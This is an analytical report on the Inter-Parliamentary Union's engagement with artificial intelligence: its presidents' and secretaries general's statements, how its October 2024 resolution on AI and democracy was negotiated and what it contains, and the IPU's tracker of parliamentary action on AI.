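# The Inter-Parliamentary Union on artificial intelligence: its leaders, its 2024 resolution and what followed

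## The Inter-Parliamentary Union, its leaders and their views on AI

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) is the world organisation of national parliaments. Parliamentarians founded it in 1889 to promote peace through dialogue between legislators, and by the IPU's own count 184 of the world's 189 national parliaments now belong to it. The newest member, the parliament of the Pacific island state of Naoero (Nauru), joined in October 2026. The IPU has had its secretariat in Geneva since 1921 and holds an Assembly twice a year. It aims to complement the diplomacy of ministers and ambassadors with contact between legislators, according to *Inter-Parliamentary Union*, a guide from its British group (BGIPU).

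Artificial intelligence (AI) is a recent addition to the agenda of the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU). In October 2024 the IPU Assembly adopted a resolution on how AI affects democratic government, the rule of law and people's rights, and much of the IPU's later work on AI follows from it.

### What the IPU can and cannot do

At the Assembly, delegations of members of parliament (MPs) debate and adopt resolutions, which are recommendations and not legally binding. Even when a delegation votes for a resolution, whether its parliament then passes a law or holds a hearing depends on domestic politics.

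The main decision-making body is the Governing Council, whose members are also parliamentarians and which elects the two people who speak for the organisation. When it announced the latest election of a Secretary General, the IPU (2026) explained that a parliament may cast three votes if its delegation is gender-balanced and one if it is single-sex, regardless of the country's size.

The President, a serving MP, is the IPU's political head and holds office for three years. The President chairs the statutory meetings and represents the IPU at global events, according to BGIPU's *Dr Tulia Ackson elected new President of the IPU*, and must keep a seat in parliament for the whole term. Johannes Virolainen of Finland gave way to an interim president in 1983 after losing his seat, according to the IPU's list of past presidents. The Secretary General is the chief executive, who runs the Geneva secretariat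 and reports to the governing bodies. The Secretary General serves four years and can be re-elected twice.

Neither the IPU's President nor its Secretary General can commit a member parliament to anything. Both have a public platform, and the Secretary General also has a staff. Their statements on AI are therefore best read as attempts to influence what 184 parliaments discuss.

### The absence of the US Congress

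The United States Congress, one of the IPU's nine original members in 1889, left more than twenty years ago. Its absence matters for the IPU's work on AI because many of the leading AI companies are American. BGIPU (2021) dates the last full bipartisan delegation to 1994 and attributes the decline in participation to growing American doubts about whether multilateral bodies served the national interest.

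In October 1998 Congress passed a law that would end American participation in the IPU on 1 October 1999 unless the Secretary of State certified that the annual US contribution would stay under a set cap. The Secretary did not certify this, according to an editorial note in Justia's *2002 U.S. Code* (2002), and the authority to take part lapsed. A formal notice of departure followed in September 2000, and in 2003 the IPU suspended Congress for unpaid dues. In January 2021 the chair of the British group, Harriett Baldwin, wrote to the leaders of both houses of Congress urging them to rejoin. An IPU text from about the same time, in Folketinget's *Dansk Interparlamentarisk Gruppes bestyrelse 2020-21*, a Danish parliamentary document, lists Congress among the parliaments outside the organisation. Congress appears to have stayed outside since, although individual members take part in IPU events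 on AI.

The gap is serious for AI because Congress is the only legislature that can write federal law for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. China's parliament, by contrast, sent a delegation to the Assembly that adopted the AI resolution (IPU, 2024). Other parliaments can still regulate American companies, but mainly by setting conditions for doing business in their own markets.

### Who has led it

Duarte Pacheco, a Portuguese MP, became President in November 2020 after what the IPU (2020) called an unprecedented online election. Tulia Ackson, then Speaker of Tanzania's National Assembly, succeeded him in October 2023, winning 57% of the vote against three other candidates. Ackson's term ended on 9 October 2026 at the Assembly in Arusha, Tanzania, where Milton Dick, Speaker of Australia's House of Representatives, won the presidency for 2026 to 2029. Dick received 182 votes, or 56%, against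 two rivals (Umoru, 2026).

The post of Secretary General changed hands less often. Martin Chungong of Cameroon won it in 2014 and held it for the maximum of three terms, until 30 June 2026. At the last re-election, the IPU (2021) noted that Chungong was the first African and the first non-European in the job. Anda Filip of Romania won 72% of the vote in April 2026 and took over on 1 July. Filip had worked at the IPU for more than twenty years, including eight as its Permanent Observer to the United Nations in New York. That experience is useful because the IPU wants parliaments to have a voice in UN talks on AI.

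AI became a political subject during Chungong's twelve years in office, and most of the public statements IPU leaders have made about it are Chungong's.

### Pacheco, Montevideo and the first article on AI

There is little on record about Pacheco's views on AI. On 30 June 2022, for the IPU's 133rd anniversary, Pacheco described a world "facing war, famine and the climate emergency" (IPU, 2022). The list did not include AI, which is unsurprising a few months before the release of ChatGPT.

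That had changed by the last weeks of Pacheco's presidency. From 25 to 27 September 2023, the IPU and the parliament of Uruguay held the Second World Summit of the Committees of the Future in Montevideo. Committees of the future are parliamentary bodies that study long-term trends so that a legislature can prepare for them, and the IPU (2023) announced that this summit would particularly emphasise AI and its relation to democracy. More than 300 parliamentarians, experts and practitioners from 70 parliaments attended, according to the outcome document, the IPU's *Second World Summit of the Committees of the Future 2023* (2023). India's four-member delegation asked for a global framework for AI modelled on the arms treaty and other conventions, according to The Federal's *AI in parliaments*. The French programme, the IPU's *Intégrer le futur au présent*, lists Pacheco as a speaker at the opening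 session, alongside Uruguay's president, but no text of the speech seems to be public.

The fullest early statement came from the secretariat. In June 2023 the IPU began a series of five articles on AI and democracy with an opinion piece by Chungong, *Democracy is resilient, but AI needs regulation and careful management*. Chungong used social media as the model for thinking about AI. False stories written by humans had already disrupted vaccination campaigns and climate policy, he argued, and AI would increase their volume and speed. It would also make private data easier to exploit for electoral advantage, as in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy used Facebook users' data for political campaigns. Chungong worried about convincing fakes on the eve of an election, surveillance of restless populations, and mass unemployment creating "the conditions for fascism".

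The dangers this article describes come mostly from the misuse of AI "in the wrong hands", and it hardly mentions the companies that build AI. Chungong attributes the fear that AI could outwit or destroy humans to "some experts" and does not build an agenda around it, though the article adds that caution is right when the worst outcomes are so bad. To counter misuse, it recommends teaching people to spot disinformation, regulating the use of private data, protecting parliaments and the media, and sharing guidelines between countries. Chungong ends "respectfully upbeat" about democracy's resilience, arguing that social media was an early stress test and that parliaments adapted. This conclusion is weakly supported, since the same article describes at some length the damage that social media did.

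### Ackson: rules almost from scratch

Ackson took office as work on the resolution was beginning and approached AI as a problem of missing law. Ackson's best-known remark came at a workshop on 25 March 2024, during the Assembly in Geneva. Ackson said that parliaments are rarely called on to act where so little legislation exists, and that they now had to create a regulatory framework for AI "almost from scratch" while the technology kept changing. Ackson called this a big challenge and perhaps also a big opportunity for regional and international cooperation. The two MPs who drafted the resolution, Michelle Rempel Garner of Canada and Neema Lugangira of Tanzania, quote the remark in their explanatory memorandum, *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (2024).

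Ackson's remark was a fair description of AI-specific law for most of the parliaments in the room, but it was less true of law in general. The European Parliament had approved the EU's AI Act twelve days earlier, so there was at least one major law to use as a model. At the same Assembly, speakers from two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, presented AI to the IPU's Standing Committee on Democracy and Human Rights in a session that stressed the need to ground regulation in existing norms such as international human rights law. A parliament that believes it is starting from nothing may wait years for a comprehensive AI act, when it could check at once whether its laws on discrimination, privacy and elections already cover what an algorithm does. Ackson's remark does not rule out starting from existing law, but it does not suggest it either.

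Ackson also told the workshop that the framework should let everyone share in AI's potential benefits while managing the risks. The committee had heard that 2.6 billion people were still offline and had gained little from AI. The concern for poorer countries here is that they lack access to AI's benefits.

Ackson made a second notable statement at the opening of the October 2024 Assembly, whose general debate covered science and technology as a whole. According to the proceedings, Ackson cited the splitting of the atom as a warning, because a discovery with seemingly limitless potential for good had also made unprecedented destruction possible. Ackson said the world was at a similar crossroads with AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. Ackson named the risks as misinformation, threats to human rights, wider social and economic gaps and new weapons, and called for action in three areas: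 legislation and regulation, oversight and accountability, and public engagement and education.

States responded to nuclear technology with treaties and international inspection, much as the Indian delegation in Montevideo had wanted for AI. Ackson compared AI to the atom but did not call for similar measures, at least in the summary that the IPU published. A national parliament can act alone in all three of Ackson's areas. That suits an organisation of parliaments, but it leaves the most serious danger implied by the comparison without a matching remedy.

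Chungong and Dan Carden, a British MP who chaired the board of the IPU's young parliamentarians, also spoke that morning. Chungong talked about science and technology in general, recalled how quickly the world had developed Covid-19 vaccines, and promoted a new report on how parliaments use digital tools. Carden drew a comparison with the industrial revolution and argued that technology is neither good nor bad in itself, and that its effects depend on whose interests it serves. Within a year, Chungong was making a similar argument.

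AI was one theme among several for Ackson. The Citizen's *IPU set for historic leadership change* lists Ackson's causes as the representation of African parliaments, climate change, health and digital cooperation, and the IPU's short account of the presidency focuses on diplomacy and peace and doesn't mention AI. Still, Ackson publicly backed the resolution. According to the Science4Parliament Podcast, Ackson opened the expert workshops that preceded it and presented the text there as leadership and guidance for parliaments.

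### Chungong: AI as a question of power

Chungong's later statements are sharper than the 2023 article and have a different target. Chungong made the first in Abu Dhabi on 7 October 2025, at a forum on AI legislation, at the invitation of the parliament of the United Arab Emirates. *Best Legislative Practices in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (Chungong, 2025) warns chiefly that AI concentrates power, which could gather in a few technology companies, a few countries, and "a few hands within our own governments". Chungong said that building AI in only a handful of languages, for a handful of countries, would result in "digital colonialism by another name". Chungong cited internet governance as a bad precedent, because it had left much of the world as consumers of a system that others shaped, and saw only a brief window to avoid repeating it.

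The speech also contains Chungong's most practical proposals. Chungong sorted AI questions by the level at which they should be decided. Autonomous weapons, the protection of critical infrastructure and fundamental rights may need international frameworks. Each nation should decide how to balance privacy and innovation, support national languages and meet its particular economic needs. Regional groups fall between these levels and can agree on more detail than the whole world can. For parliaments, Chungong recommended dedicated bodies to oversee AI, training in how it works, consultation with the people it affects, and rules flexible enough for future capabilities.

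In one passage, Chungong went further than Pacheco or Ackson. He included "even existential risks from advanced AI systems" among the harms that parliaments must address, and urged legislators to use their political and economic influence to require investment in AI safety and alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. On this view, companies that want to operate in a country's market should have to meet standards that protect its citizens. Control over market access is the only leverage that parliaments outside the United States plainly have over American companies, though a country with a small market has little leverage unless it acts with others.

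Four months later, as governments and companies met in New Delhi for the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Chungong turned the theme of power into a full argument. The opinion piece, Chungong, in *AI is a question of power*, proceeds roughly as follows:

- AI's benefits are real, but algorithmic systems already help decide who receives public services, who gets credit and whom the authorities flag for surveillance. The people who design and run them also gain influence over the information that voters see.
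- This power is concentrating. A handful of technology corporations have market values above the entire stock markets of major industrialised nations, while millions of workers in the Global South earn a pittance labelling the data on which the systems depend.
- Choices about AI trade innovation against safety, efficiency against equity, and profit against the public interest. Such choices are political, and a democracy should make them openly and hold someone accountable for them.
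- Governance is falling behind. No nation can govern AI alone, international rules are fragmented and contain few binding commitments, and voluntary pledges and self-regulation by industry will not fill the gap.
- Parliaments can help to fill it, because they make law, hold governments to account and hear directly from the people affected, such as workers whom automation has displaced or parents worried about their children. They should therefore be "a standing feature of international AI governance".

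The third step is the strongest because it relies only on the observation that these trade-offs have winners and losers and that companies now settle many of them in private. It doesn't need a forecast about where AI is heading. The second step is weaker than it seems, because a share price reflects what investors expect to earn, and a company can be enormously valuable without controlling anything a voter would recognise as a public decision.

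Chungong's argument also shifts between two kinds of power. The systems in the first step, which sort welfare claimants and borrowers, generally belong to government agencies and banks, over which parliaments already have authority. Most parliaments have little power over the corporations in the second step, and the legislature with the most is not an IPU member. The argument therefore makes a good case for parliamentary scrutiny of how AI is used at home. It is less convincing on how 184 parliaments would disperse the power of a few companies abroad, a difficulty Chungong does not address.

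Chungong made much the same case in person at the summit on 20 February 2026. *Democracy Cannot Be Automated* (Chungong, 2026), the speech given there, adds that parliaments that try AI in their own work will understand it better when they regulate it. It also repeats a claim, which Chungong credited to MPs at a conference in Malaysia, that a traffic management system in Amsterdam had steered congestion into poor neighbourhoods because the algorithm had learned that residents there lacked the political influence to object. Chungong gave no study or official finding to support this claim, so it should carry little weight until someone documents it.

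Both New Delhi texts are narrower than the Abu Dhabi speech. They omit the warning about power gathering inside governments. They also omit existential risks and the demand for spending on safety, leaving only a general reference to "red lines", meaning absolute limits on what AI may do. Chungong did not explain the change, but it may reflect the occasion, since inequality is a natural topic for a summit about development in the Global South. Ackson wanted poorer countries to receive the benefits of AI, whereas Chungong wanted them to help write the rules and pointed out that their workers were already bearing some of the harm.

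It is hard to separate Chungong's own thinking from the organisation's line. The complaint of a "widening gap" between the speed of AI development and the capacity of institutions appears in nearly the same words in the Kuala Lumpur Declaration, the text of the November 2025 conference in Malaysia, which the IPU published. In New Delhi, Chungong quoted the participants there as declaring, "We do not accept the concentration of power", but he had told the Abu Dhabi forum "We cannot accept the concentration of power" a month before they met. The IPU was one of the conference's organisers, so the parliamentarians may well have taken the phrase from its secretariat. That does not make the declaration insincere, but it is weaker evidence of an independent demand from parliaments than Chungong's use of it suggests.

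The IPU now goes further on extreme risks than Chungong did in New Delhi. Its standing introduction to the subject, *Artificial intelligence*, describes "potential extinction‑level events" as a particularly alarming risk and calls for a global response that involves the Global South.

### Filip, Dick and the 2027–2031 strategy

Neither of the current leaders has yet set out a distinct view of AI in public. In Filip's first month, the IPU (2026) argued in a report from a week of UN meetings on AI in Geneva that democratic bodies must govern the technology and should not leave the task to technical experts. That is the organisation's position, which Filip inherited. Magoma (2026) reported in *‘No Winners And Losers’* that Dick's first address as President was about unity after a contested election. The clearest sign of interest in AI so far is that Dick is listed to give the opening remarks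 at an IPU webinar, *Extreme risks from AI*.

Filip also has to carry out a new strategy for 2027 to 2031, which the IPU prepared through seven months of consultation ending in April 2026. The IPU's *Anda Filip takes office* (2026) lists three objectives, which are strong and inclusive parliaments; parliamentary diplomacy and joint action to prevent conflict and build peaceful societies; and a more democratic and accountable IPU with closer ties among its members. AI is not a separate objective. The closest item in the announcement is "digital maturity", meaning how well parliaments use technology themselves, which appears in a list of existing work that the strategy builds on. The list also includes better parliamentary oversight of key international agreements, and work on AI could fit under either heading. It would then have to compete for staff and money with gender parity, youth participation,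 the Sustainable Development Goals and climate action, all of which the list names.

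## How the 2024 resolution was negotiated and what it asks for

The IPU's resolution on AI took a year, from a debate in Luanda in October 2023 to its adoption in Geneva on 17 October 2024. The first draft had nine operative paragraphs, the numbered parts of a resolution that set out the requested actions. The final text has 25. Most of the additions came from other delegations, and the IPU published their written amendments, so readers can see what each delegation requested and whether it was accepted.

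### The co-rapporteurs and their workshops

Michelle Rempel Garner of Canada and Neema Lugangira of Tanzania were the co-rapporteurs, the MPs who draft a resolution and steer it through committee. Rempel Garner already had negotiating experience at the IPU. She had guided the committees that drafted emergency resolutions at two earlier Assemblies, in Kigali and Manama, according to the *Report of the Canadian Group of the Inter-Parliamentary Union*.

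Lugangira's background was in digital policy. She founded and chaired the African Parliamentary Network on Internet Governance, according to the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy. The World Economic Forum's biography, *Neema Lugangira*, credits her with leading the effort that made gender-based violence in elections, including online abuse, an offence in Tanzania, though such biographies tend to overstate their subjects' roles. Online abuse of women became one of the resolution's main subjects. She sat in parliament until 2025, and the OECD's *Neema Lugangira* lists her as a former MP.

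The two began planning a resolution in Luanda, where interested delegates discussed AI. In December 2023 they decided to hold three online workshops before drafting it. As Rempel Garner and Lugangira recount, the first workshop, on 22 January 2024, covered recent advances in AI. One of its two speakers was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who founded the Mila research institute in Montreal. The second, on 15 February, covered AI's effects on work, warfare, human rights and democratic institutions. The third, on 6 March, compared regulatory approaches, with officials from the Bahamas, the European Commission and the UN. Later that month, Lugangira told the committee that the workshops had drawn 204, 101 and 147 parliamentarians respectively, from 110 national parliaments (IPU record).

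That committee, the Standing Committee on Democracy and Human Rights, held a preparatory debate on 25 March 2024. Rempel Garner said the draft had to be based on consensus and that the Global South needed a stronger voice. Lugangira wanted to discuss the extraction and abuse of data, deepfakes and online violence against women. At a workshop the same day, Ackson spoke of making rules "almost from scratch". Participants there also raised election interference and objected to a handful of multinational companies dictating policy. The final text included nearly all of these concerns, but not election interference.

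The Assembly also adopted a separate resolution that month on autonomous weapon systems and AI, which came from its committee on peace and security. Austria later proposed that the October text recall it and the danger to human rights from uncontrolled use of such weapons, but the final version does not mention it.

### What the delegations wanted

The draft that Rempel Garner and Lugangira submitted on 25 July 2024 filled less than two pages. It asked parliaments to develop AI laws quickly, review existing ones urgently and legislate against deepfake intimate images. It also called for international cooperation, education and tools for tracing online content. By October, 26 parliaments had sent in 194 amendments, and the Forum of Women Parliamentarians, the IPU's body for women MPs, had added three more. The committee accepted all three of the Forum's amendments, according to the German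 delegation's report, *149. Versammlung der Interparlamentarischen Union* (Bundestag, 2025).

The amendments to Rempel Garner and Lugangira's draft show four main lines of argument, although some parliaments pursued more than one.

**Rights and treaties.** France, Germany, Romania and Lithuania wanted the resolution to cite the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, adopted in May 2024 as the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of European states, separate from the EU, but countries outside Europe can also join the convention. IPU resolutions are not binding, so there is a good case for using one to point parliaments towards a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it. However, the draft also called for every region to have a say, and a European organisation had produced this treaty.

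Russia asked for a paragraph against sanctions on AI systems and equipment. Iran wanted to replace the call for AI laws with a request that parliaments pass nothing that would disrupt the AI supply chain. Nicaragua wanted respect for each state's sovereignty. All three governments are under Western sanctions, and a government can invoke sovereignty to deflect criticism of how it uses AI against its own people. But export restrictions do limit who can build AI, and a small state that depends on foreign systems has reason to worry about losing control over its own affairs.

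**Access and development.** Pakistan proposed equitable access to AI, help building capacity and a leading role for the UN. Azerbaijan wanted richer and poorer countries to cooperate on infrastructure, and Thailand stressed that developing countries struggle to keep up with innovation. They argue that a country without good connectivity or skills can suffer AI's harms, such as disinformation, while missing most of its benefits. The weakness of these proposals is that they hardly address who would pay.

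India asked for language that would enable innovation. It also wanted to replace the draft's criticism of lobbying by big technology companies with a recognition that companies need to work together on safe AI. A less hostile tone has some merit, since governments depend on companies for technical knowledge. But India also wanted parliaments to "show urgency" in developing laws, which goes further than the final text.

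### How the committee settled disputes

The committee met on 14, 15 and 16 October 2024, with Lugangira taking part remotely. On the last day the co-rapporteurs presented a revised draft, and the committee adopted it by acclamation. The Assembly adopted it unanimously the next day. The IPU's record of the proceedings does not show how the committee chose between competing amendments.

The climate resolution of March 2024 is a useful comparison because its negotiation is better documented. It drew 293 amendments, and its co-rapporteurs automatically accepted any addition that more than three countries had proposed. After the committee adopted the text, delegates could state reservations, which an IPU official said would appear in the final version. The IPU recorded that India dissociated itself from the whole resolution, China expressed reservations about some paragraphs, and Russia objected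 to the emphasis on methane and the mention of armed conflict.

The adopted AI resolution, by contrast, carries no reservations. Those that Argentina, Palestine and Russia voiced at the closing sitting concerned the procedure for a different resolution, on multilateralism. The committee on AI also seems to have followed a different rule. Four parliaments asked for a mention of the Council of Europe treaty, which would have been enough under the climate rule, but the resolution does not mention it. The record does not identify who objected. Russia is a plausible candidate, since the Council of Europe expelled it in 2022, but this is a guess.

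### What changed between draft and final text

The most important change was to drop the call for speed. The July draft called on parliaments to "quickly develop" strong legal frameworks. Switzerland proposed "adopt or maintain" instead, and the final paragraph 4 uses those words, preceded by "effectively and transparently". A parliament that already has an AI law, or thinks its general laws are strong enough, can now say that it complies. The new wording has a respectable source, since the treaty also uses "adopt or maintain", as Germany's amendment shows. The final text also asks parliaments to "give priority to" reviewing their laws, where the draft had asked them to do so urgently.

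Some summaries got this wording wrong. BGIPU reported that the resolution urges parliaments to "swiftly" develop legal frameworks, which is close to the July draft but not to the adopted text. The Dutch parliament's *Verslag van de zittingen van de Assemblee van de Interparlementaire Unie* (Staten-Generaal, 2024) correctly uses the Dutch for "adopt or maintain".

The tone towards AI also softened. The draft used the word "Alarmed" to introduce the considerable impacts that AI had already had on democracy, human rights and the rule of law. France wanted to call these impacts negative and Romania adverse, while India wanted to replace "Alarmed" with "Noting". The final text uses "Noting" and drops "considerable", but it adds a list of harms, including disinformation, incitement to extremism and violations of privacy.

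The paragraph on big technology companies, by contrast, kept the word "Alarmed" and became much harsher. Germany added that companies were asserting control over training data, and thus over AI's development, to the detriment of the global community. Thailand added references to the manipulation of personal data, unethical marketing and biased algorithms. India proposed a friendlier replacement, and South Korea tried to limit the criticism to "certain" companies, but both attempts failed.

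The resolution is easier on governments than on companies. Sweden proposed naming "totalitarian states" alongside the companies as lobbyists for self-serving rules, and warning that totalitarian regimes might use AI for their own ends. France proposed a warning against AI as a means of repression. None of this wording was adopted. Delegations can more easily agree to criticise companies than to accept criticism that some of them would recognise as aimed at their own governments, and the United States, where most of the leading companies are based, had no delegation at the talks.

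The committee did accept one substantial text on governments' own conduct. Paragraph 18, which follows Thailand's amendment almost word for word, asks parliaments to move faster against AI-enabled surveillance and biometric categorisation, the sorting of people by bodily characteristics. It describes these practices as a threat to fundamental rights when they serve "unwarranted political surveillance". The word "unwarranted" limits the paragraph's reach, because few governments would describe their own surveillance that way.

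The result on sovereignty was mixed. Nicaragua's proposed phrase "State sovereignty" was added to the list in paragraph 6 of things that legal loopholes should not endanger, and the preamble calls for any initiative to regulate AI to recognise national sovereignty. Nicaragua's parliament is not on the IPU's attendance list, so someone else presumably took up the phrase. The paragraphs against sanctions proposed by Russia and Iran failed.

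Paragraph 19 urges parliaments and the IPU to oppose the international "decoupling" of data sets and AI models, meaning their separation into national or regional systems that do not mix. Germany proposed it, with the stated purpose of preventing censorship and keeping AI culturally open. A delegation that dislikes export controls can read the paragraph as support for its view, while Germany can read it as a criticism of states that build closed, censored systems. Being open to both readings probably helped the paragraph win support.

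Negotiators also kept the substance of some proposals but dropped the names of the documents behind them. Romania wanted to welcome the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024, for its "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach" to AI governance. The final preamble keeps the phrase but credits it to unnamed "ongoing initiatives". France lost the reference to the Council of Europe treaty but secured paragraph 5, on transparency, accountability and redress for victims. The French delegation's report, *Compte rendu de la participation du Groupe français de l'Union interparlementaire*, calls these fundamental principles of the treaty. The resolution names only two international documents, the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, in a sentence that China wrote.

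Some accounts of who shaped the resolution do not fully match the written record. The Groupe français de l'UIP says French amendments secured warnings about surveillance and disinformation campaigns, but the surveillance paragraph is Thailand's and the closest passage on disinformation follows South Africa's wording. The Bundestag says German amendments strengthened protection for disabled people, but Germany's written proposals do not mention disabled people, while Thailand's do. The India Education Diary's *149th Assembly of Inter-Parliamentary Union Concludes with Key Resolutions* says the Indian MP Sasmit Patra co-drafted the resolution. For this resolution, the official record names only Rempel Garner and Lugangira, and it lists Patra as a co-rapporteur for a later one on illegal adoption. The Canadian Group of the IPU (2024) said that it had led the efforts, which seems fair given Rempel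 Garner's role.

### What the 25 paragraphs ask for

The text that Rempel Garner and Lugangira presented to the Assembly covers a lot of ground in no strict order. Grouped by theme, its operative paragraphs ask for the following:

| Theme | Paragraphs | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Law and accountability | 4, 5, 6, 9, 22 | Adopt or maintain strong AI laws; require transparency; give victims redress; close loopholes; stop biased data from perpetuating discrimination; make companies disclose how they use data and reach decisions |
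| Deepfakes and women's rights | 7, 8, 10 | Act against gender-based violence that AI enables; legislate against deepfake intimate images, hate speech and incitement; help women into science and technology |
| Surveillance, privacy and security | 11, 18, 23 | Provide tools to check whether content is authentic; tackle political surveillance; set cybersecurity standards for AI |
| Labour | 15 | Prepare for automation with education, training and support for affected workers |
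| Global South and access | 1, 2, 3, 12, 19 | Close digital divides; give all countries an equal part in debates on AI rules; support many languages; oppose decoupling |
| Capacity | 13, 14, 16, 17 | Make AI a priority for debate; train MPs and staff; set up specialised bodies; inform the public |
| Research | 20, 21 | Support independent research and work on health, education and climate |
| IPU and multilateral bodies | 24, 25 | Explore ways for parliaments to contribute to multilateral talks on AI; keep working on the subject |

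Paragraph 5 is the most useful for a legislator because it describes what a law should contain. A parliament could check an AI bill against it and find, for instance, that the bill gives people no way to appeal when an algorithm wrongly refuses them a benefit. Paragraph 10 is similarly concrete about deepfakes. But twelve of the 25 paragraphs do not name anyone who should act. Some of these plainly concern lawmakers, but the labour paragraph could be for governments, employers or schools, and the paragraph on company disclosure does not specify who should set the standards.

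Paragraph 24, which started as a Romanian proposal, is the one that gives the IPU a specific task. Romania wanted it to name the UN's planned Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The final text refers only to "multilateral organizations", which is less specific but also covers bodies outside the UN.

### What is missing

The final text leaves out several proposals that would have made the resolution easier to enforce. France proposed regulatory bodies to supervise the development of AI. Finland wanted officials to supervise and be responsible for the AI systems that public authorities use. Germany asked for compulsory watermarks on AI-generated content. The "specialized bodies" in paragraph 14 are meant to help parliaments understand technology, and nothing suggests that they would have power over companies. Sweden called for research free of "political or commercial interests", but the final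 text asks only for independent research with high ethical standards.

The resolution also sets no deadlines and does not require members to report on progress, though the IPU generally expects them to follow up on its resolutions. The committee did agree to hold a follow-up debate in April 2025. *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), an IPU motion from April, described the resolution as a "comprehensive mandate". The resolution covers a wide range of subjects, but a mandate usually also specifies who must do what and by when.

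The IPU also adopted a Charter on the Ethics of Science and Technology at the October Assembly. The charter recommends that legislators scrutinise bills with checklists, consult civil society and maintain structures that bring them evidence (IPU, 2024).

The resolution never mentions elections, a surprising omission in a text about democracy from a gathering of elected politicians. Bahrain proposed legal mechanisms to protect the electoral process from AI-generated falsehoods, and MPs had raised the problem in March. The preamble does warn more generally that disinformation undermines democratic institutions.

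The resolution leaves out loss of control over AI, meaning systems that people can no longer correct or stop, for a different reason. No delegation asked for it in writing, even though Bengio, who has warned of it publicly, had spoken at the first workshop. None of the published amendments mentions the danger, and the closest, Austria's, is about weapons, so rival states did not bargain the subject away. The nearest wording in the resolution is the general phrase "risks to humanity" in paragraph 1.

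### Did vagueness buy unanimity?

There is good evidence for the sceptical view that France, China, Russia and Iran can all accept a text only if it requires very little of them. The committee dropped the July draft's call to develop laws quickly. It also left out the proposed references to a binding treaty and to repression, which were likely to divide the states present. The climate resolution, by contrast, kept its provisions on methane and lost India's support as a result. Divisive material was also cut from the resolution on multilateralism. The Groupe français de l'UIP reports that its drafters deleted every mention of a specific conflict, including the war in Ukraine, before the Assembly adopted it unanimously.

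Negotiating for unanimity weakened the text in some ways but also added substance. The July draft was already vague and had nothing on redress for victims, company disclosure or surveillance. Amendments added all three, and the final version is fuller than the draft on most subjects.

A common minimum is still useful among states that agree on little else. An MP whose delegation accepted paragraph 5 can ask a minister why the government's AI bill offers no redress, and the minister cannot easily dismiss the idea as foreign. This works best where parliament can question the government but has not yet settled its approach to AI. It is least effective where parliament has no real independence, which is often where the danger of political surveillance is greatest.

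On balance, the sceptic is right about what states do with AI but mostly wrong about what companies do with it. Legislators can use the resolution's language on deepfakes, disclosure and redress. Its paragraph on surveillance is strong but contains a qualifier that any government can use as an excuse.

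## Whether parliaments act on the resolution: the tracker, the guidelines and the follow-up

The 2024 resolution is not binding, so its value depends on whether parliaments act differently because of it. The IPU argues that knowledge and examples spread between parliaments. An MP who can see how other parliaments have investigated AI or outlawed sexual deepfakes has less to work out alone, and can cite them when a minister says it is too early to act. The IPU's *Contrôle parlementaire en matière d'IA* (2026), a summary of a webinar for legislators, argues that exchanges between parliaments speed up learning.

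Parliaments might have acted on AI without the resolution. By October 2024, ChatGPT was almost two years old, deepfakes were already hurting people, and the EU's AI Act was in force, so a parliament that passed an AI law in 2025 had plenty of reasons to do so apart from the IPU. Good evidence of the resolution's influence would be a bill or committee report that cites it as a reason, or new activity in a parliament that had shown no interest in AI before. Such evidence is scarce, although the IPU has built useful tools and parliaments use some of them.

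### The AI policy tracker

The IPU's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025) is a web page with an entry for each country. It lists legislative reviews, reports, resolutions, inquiries, working groups and policy discussions. Parliaments supply the information, and the IPU updates the page every month. The IPU first compiled the data in February 2025, four months after the resolution. The page covered 37 countries that June, according to the IPU's *The role of parliaments in shaping our digital future*, and 57 in November, according to the IPU's *Global legislators call for AI guardrails*. By 25 May 2026 it covered 68, a little over a third of the countries with a national parliament.

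Three entries show how much the contents vary:

- South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into one AI law in December 2024. The law set up a national AI committee and a safety research institute, and it regulates high-impact and generative AI.
- Kenya's National Assembly adopted a motion in June 2025 that called for a regulatory framework. In February 2026 the Senate began work on a bill that would create an AI regulator and classify systems by risk.
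- New Zealand's parliament received a bill on deepfakes in May 2025. The entry also records a talk between a parliamentary friendship group and an American AI expert, which the US Embassy had suggested.

Each of these countries adds one to the total. So does Singapore, whose parliament has banned election deepfakes but, according to its entry, has had no comprehensive legislative discussion of AI. The total shows only how many parliaments have done something about AI, so an MP looking for examples to follow has to read the entries.

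The growth from 37 to 68 is also hard to interpret, because some of it comes from the IPU learning about older work, so it doesn't mean that 31 parliaments took up AI within a year. The German entry goes back to a committee of inquiry set up in 2018, Peru's to a law of July 2023, and Bahrain's to a bill that its upper house approved in April 2024.

The tracker records some influences on legislation, mainly the EU's AI Act. The IPU says the Act has shaped legislation in Morocco, Peru and Türkiye, and inspired Brazil's main AI bill. Russia's upper house formed a working group in January 2025 to study foreign regulatory models, including the AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. No entry seems to credit the IPU resolution with influencing a law. The IPU would have good reason to record such a link, so its absence is evidence against a strong influence. That evidence isn't conclusive,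 though. Drafters can copy provisions from a detailed statute like the AI Act, while the resolution's general aims could influence an MP without leaving a trace in a bill.

Deepfake laws are probably the best evidence that parliaments are acting on the resolution, which asks them to legislate against fake intimate images. Cyprus and Latvia both passed laws covering AI-generated images of real people in March 2026, and bills were pending in Belgium and Uruguay two months later. But a simpler explanation is that legislators are responding to the abuse of their constituents, which gives them reason to propose a ban without the IPU's suggestion. In January 2026, for example, British MPs debated social media tools that were producing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent.

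The tracker also cannot show whether a law works, because it records what parliaments do and rarely what happens afterwards. Its entries can be out of date too. Khusela Sangoni, who chairs the South African parliament's committee on digital technology, told the May 2026 webinar that the government had published a draft AI policy and then withdrawn it. Members of the public had pointed out, among other things, that someone had used AI to write parts of it (IPU). Five days after the webinar, the tracker still described the policy as heading for cabinet approval and public consultation.

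### Guidelines for parliaments' own use of AI

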